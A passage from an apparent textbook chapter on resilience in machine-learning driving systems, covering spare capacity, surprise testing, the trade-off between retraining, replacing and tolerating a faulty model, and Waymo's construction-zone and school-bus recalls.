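- **Decompensation.** Problems multiply faster than the organisation can respond, until it has nothing left to respond with.
- **Working at cross-purposes.** Each group pursues its own goal and makes another group's job harder. For example, one team might reduce false reports of pedestrians without knowing that the planning team relied on those cautious reports when it set passing speeds.
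- **Getting stuck in outdated approaches.** People explain away evidence that conditions have changed. A company with a very accurate classifier might treat each report of a missed wheelchair user as an isolated case.

Better classifiers make surprises rarer but don't eliminate them, because every system still has limits. Its resources are finite and its environment changes. Engineers may also have less practice at dealing with the rare events that exceed those limits. In *The Discovery of Graceful Extensibility Reframes the Pursuit of Autonomy*, Woods reports hearing since the 1980s that better AI will remove the problem, and answers that new examples of sudden collapse keep appearing.

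### A narrower meaning of resilience

Engineers who certify aircraft, trains and cars often use "resilience" in a narrower sense. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, treat it as a synonym for fault tolerance, the ability to continue operating after an error or fault. They divide the conditions a system may meet into four nested zones. In the innermost zone, the learned component works as intended. In the second, the component still handles unusual inputs, which they call robustness. In the third, the component fails but the rest of the system prevents a wider failure, which they call resilience. In the outermost, the whole system fails.

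Monitors, omissions and fallback controllers belong to the third zone. Resilience engineering deals mainly with the outermost zone, where no planned response is left and someone has to improvise.

Delseny and colleagues list several unsolved difficulties even for the narrower kind of resilience:

- How can a system detect inputs that are corrupted or outside its domain?
- Which architectures can designers rely on, and can several different learned models protect against each other's errors?
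- Can engineers make models robust enough to need fewer safeguards?
- How can a system calculate a trustworthy index of confidence in the learned component?
- How can a system recover from an abnormal operating mode?

Designers can easily overlook how a system returns from fallback to normal operation. If a car enters its fallback mode in fog and leaves it as soon as the monitor accepts a single frame, it may switch back and forth many times a minute. The designer could instead require 30 seconds of accepted frames before the car returns to normal driving.

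The National Academies committee defined resilience as the ability to perform or recover in unexpected conditions, which is closer to Hollnagel's definition. In 2025 it found that machine-learning researchers had concentrated on performance in expected conditions and had largely not addressed resilience.

### Whether anyone can specify or test resilience

A safety assessor can check whether a car starts braking within 1.4 seconds much more easily than whether a company is good at anticipating problems. The field adds to the difficulty by defining resilience as something a system does rather than something it has. The chapter *RAG* argues that, for this reason, nobody can measure resilience by counting accidents. Taken alone, this argument would let a company call itself resilient whatever its accident record.

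The chapter's alternative is the Resilience Analysis Grid, which assesses the four abilities separately. An organisation can repeat the assessment to see which ability it is neglecting. However, ratings from the organisation's own staff are weak evidence of safety. Woods warns that people easily become overconfident about how much their system can handle.

Spare capacity is easier to specify. Woods defines the risk of saturation by comparing a system's remaining capacity with the demands of current and coming events. Remote staff who can answer 80 requests a minute and receive 40 have half their capacity in reserve, so a doubling of requests would use it all. Similarly, if a car can brake at 7 m/s² and its planned response to a doubtful label needs 2 m/s², it has 5 m/s² left for whatever the object does next. If a wet road limits braking to 4 m/s², the reserve falls to 2 m/s². A requirement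 that such responses use no more than a third of the available braking would make the car slow down earlier in the rain. Engineers can test that requirement without predicting what the surprise will be.

Drills test whether people can use the reserve. Woods cites operators of large computer networks, who accept small failures even at important times because they learn from them. Some deliberately cause faults in live systems. After each fault, they review what happened without assigning blame, knowing that the next failure will probably be different. A carmaker can deliberately mislabel pedestrians on a test track, though not on a public street, and can rehearse a sudden shortage of remote staff.

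Engineers can also test the system with failures that its designers did not plan for. The National Academies committee recommends that a separate team collect the test data, and that engineers evaluate novelty detectors on kinds of object left out of the training data. Engineers could test the whole car in the same way, for example by leaving horses out of the training data, putting a model horse on the test track and checking whether the car slows down and keeps its distance. The car passes if its response is acceptable, even if the classifier's label is wrong. Slides published by the US aviation regulator, the FAA (2022), recommend testing for hidden dependencies between components, such as two sensors that fail together because they share a clock.

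None of these tests gives a failure rate. If a car copes with 20 surprises that a test team invented, engineers can't use the formula for failure-free trials, because the 20 are not a random sample of the surprises it will meet on the road. The objection is therefore right that resilience can't be calculated, but engineers can still set requirements for reserves, drills and surprise tests, and use them alongside the risk calculation.

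### Repairing a known class of errors

Some unforeseen errors are part of a pattern. The National Academies committee found that systems in open environments need an "outer loop" in which engineers detect new phenomena, work out what they are, collect data and retrain the system. The planning software may need changes too. When a new type of vehicle appears, for instance, the classifier has to recognise it and the planner has to account for how it moves.

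Suppose incident reports suggest that a company's cars mislabel people who stand still beside signposts. A repair could proceed in seven steps:

1. **Confirm the pattern.** Engineers search recorded drives for similar scenes. They find 400, of which the classifier mislabelled 60. That is 15 percent, compared with 1 percent for other pedestrians.
2. **Restrict operation.** The company keeps its cars off streets where such scenes are common, or lowers their speed there.
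3. **Add a temporary rule.** The planner treats any upright, human-sized object beside a post as a person, which causes some needless slowing.
4. **Collect data.** Engineers gather more scenes and set some aside for testing. If they train on all of them, they can't tell whether the new model recognises people beside posts in general or only the ones it has seen.
5. **Retrain.** They mix the new pictures with the old ones, because a neural network trained only on new examples can lose much of what it learned before.
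6. **Check the old abilities.** They compare the old and new models on every class and condition that matters.
7. **Release.** The new model goes to a few cars first, and the company keeps the old version ready. It removes the restriction and the temporary rule last.

The table shows why the sixth step needs separate figures for each kind of scene. The numbers are illustrative.

| Test scenes | Number | Errors, old model | Errors, new model |
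|---|---|---|---|
| People beside posts | 1,000 | 150 | 20 |
| Other pedestrians | 20,000 | 200 | 190 |
| Cyclists | 5,000 | 25 | 60 |
| Static objects | 50,000 | 500 | 480 |
| All scenes | 76,000 | 875 | 750 |

The new model makes 14 percent fewer errors overall, and the original problem has almost disappeared, but the error rate for cyclists has more than doubled. The small improvement for other pedestrians could be the net result of 60 corrected errors and 50 new ones, so engineers should examine the new ones. They also have to measure the run-time monitor's coverage again.

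While the temporary rule is active, the car slows down whatever the label, so an absence of incidents is weak evidence that the repair worked. Engineers have to compare the new model's labels with the recordings instead. Once the rule is removed, how long they need to watch for incidents depends on how common incidents were before the repair. If the fleet used to have two a week at random, it would go two weeks without one only about 2 percent of the time if the repair had failed. If it used to have two a year, it would usually go a month without one even if the repair had failed.

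A restriction can take effect within hours. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* describes a fault in which Waymo's cars could detect standing water on faster roads and slow down without stopping. After an empty car came to an impassable flooded stretch of road on 20 April 2026, Waymo tightened its weather restrictions and changed its maps the same day. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, according to NHTSA.

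Deciding when to lift a restriction is harder. The table summarises Waymo's account of its construction-zone errors, from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six events, cars drive past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix |
| From 20 April | Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has improved the cars' awareness of closures and their response |
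| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into lanes under construction |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving again, until it finds and addresses the root causes |
| 8 June | Waymo decides to recall 3,871 vehicles |
| 16 to 29 June | The cars receive new software |
| 25 June | Waymo begins to resume freeway driving |

The May events show that the first measures were not enough. Waymo said the cars had failed to recognise the construction zones, had given the wrong priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. The June software improved recognition, changed the priorities and made the car slow down when it detected a possible construction zone. Slowing down limits the harm if the car recognises the zone late, but it does not help if the car never detects a possible zone. In November, Waymo recalled its cars again because they had entered closed freeway lanes.

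### Retraining, replacing or tolerating a faulty model

When a model is faulty, the system or its operators can retrain it, replace it with another one, or tolerate the errors for a while. Retraining is not always the best option. Research on self-adaptive systems, which change their own components while they run, treats the decision as a comparison of each option's drawbacks over a chosen period.

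Suppose a faulty model causes losses of 10 a day. An older version doesn't have the fault, but it is less useful in other ways and causes losses of 4 a day. Retraining costs 60 and takes 20 days, after which losses fall to 1 a day.

| Choice | Total cost over 30 days | Total cost over a year |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerate the faulty model | 300 | 3,650 |
| Return to the older version | 120 | 1,460 |
| Use the older version while retraining | 150 | 485 |

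The older version is cheapest if the problem will last only a month, as it might with temporary roadworks, but retraining is much cheaper over a year. The National Academies committee expects methods that switch between models or combine them to do better than a single model built to withstand every change, because that single model may have to be extremely conservative.

In a safety-critical system, people can leave only part of this decision to software. A program could switch between model versions that engineers have already approved, but a newly retrained model still needs its own tests. Tolerating an error is acceptable only if the remaining risk is acceptable, however well that option compares with the others.

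### The school-bus recall

US drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off with its red lights flashing and stop arm extended. In the 2025–26 school year, schools recorded 19 violations of this rule by Waymo's robotaxis in Austin and six in Atlanta, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Media reports prompted NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October 2025, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). In the first incident NHTSA examined, the car came from a side street, crossed in front of the bus near children who were getting off, and drove around it past the stop arm.

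Waymo explained the fault in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus moved off while the bus's lights were still flashing or its arm was out. The software includes features to avoid blocking priority vehicles such as buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, cars sometimes wrongly determined that they were blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to get out of its way.

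On this account, the car was already yielding to the bus, so perception did not cause the error. The software misjudged the situation and then prioritised the wrong goal. The older features had caused no harm of this kind until another part of the software changed. This fits the National Academies committee's warning that small changes can have very large effects on a system's behaviour. A test of the prediction software alone might well have missed the problem.

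The explanation comes from Waymo and may not cover every case. The company linked 12 police citations to this behaviour, fewer than half the number of violations the schools recorded.

Waymo's own monitoring found the first known event, on 22 September. Its engineers identified the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. The company began installing a fix on 5 November and had it in all affected cars by 17 November, eight weeks after the first known event. The new software no longer prioritized making way for another vehicle over staying stopped for a school bus.

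The Austin school district had asked Waymo to stop operating during pick-up and drop-off times. On 24 November, an NHTSA official asked the company whether it had done so (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). In early December, ABC7 News' *Waymo issues voluntary recall after recorded issues in Texas* (2025) reported that the cars would stay on the road. Waymo had recorded no collisions from the fault, and it considered how often human drivers pass school buses before deciding on a recall. But pausing for a few hours on school days would have protected children with fairly little disruption to service while the company checked its fix.

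The fix soon appeared to be incomplete. According to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*, the district counted five violations in November and another on 1 December. Some of the November violations may have happened before the car involved received the update, but the December one happened after it.

A different kind of error followed on 12 January 2026, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). A Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus in clear daylight and sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The NTSB's account is preliminary and does not yet give a probable cause.

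In this case, the car's system apparently could not identify the scene with confidence, and the person it queried gave the wrong answer. A priority rule offers little protection once the system treats the bus as inactive. A more cautious design would treat the bus as active until the car detects the arm retracting, or require a second person to confirm a "No". A wrong "No" could lead the car to hit a child, which is far worse than the brief delay caused by a wrong "Yes".

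In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the fix was adequate and determine what caused the later incidents. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said every car had the fix. The total number of incidents is not public, and the query is not a finding that the fix failed.

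Incidents may have become less frequent after the fix even if most of them happened then. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the fix was complete, while the period afterwards lasted up to 50 weeks. If there were 20 incidents in the first period and 30 in the second, the rate would have fallen from 2.2 to 0.6 a week, though school holidays account for some of the later weeks. Waymo says it has had no school-bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). Citations are an incomplete measure, since the first known event did not lead to one.

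The violations continued after the fix, but the fix may still have removed the behaviour it targeted. To find out, investigators need to know how often the cars encountered stopped school buses before and after the update, and which violations began when a car's software determined that the car was in the way.
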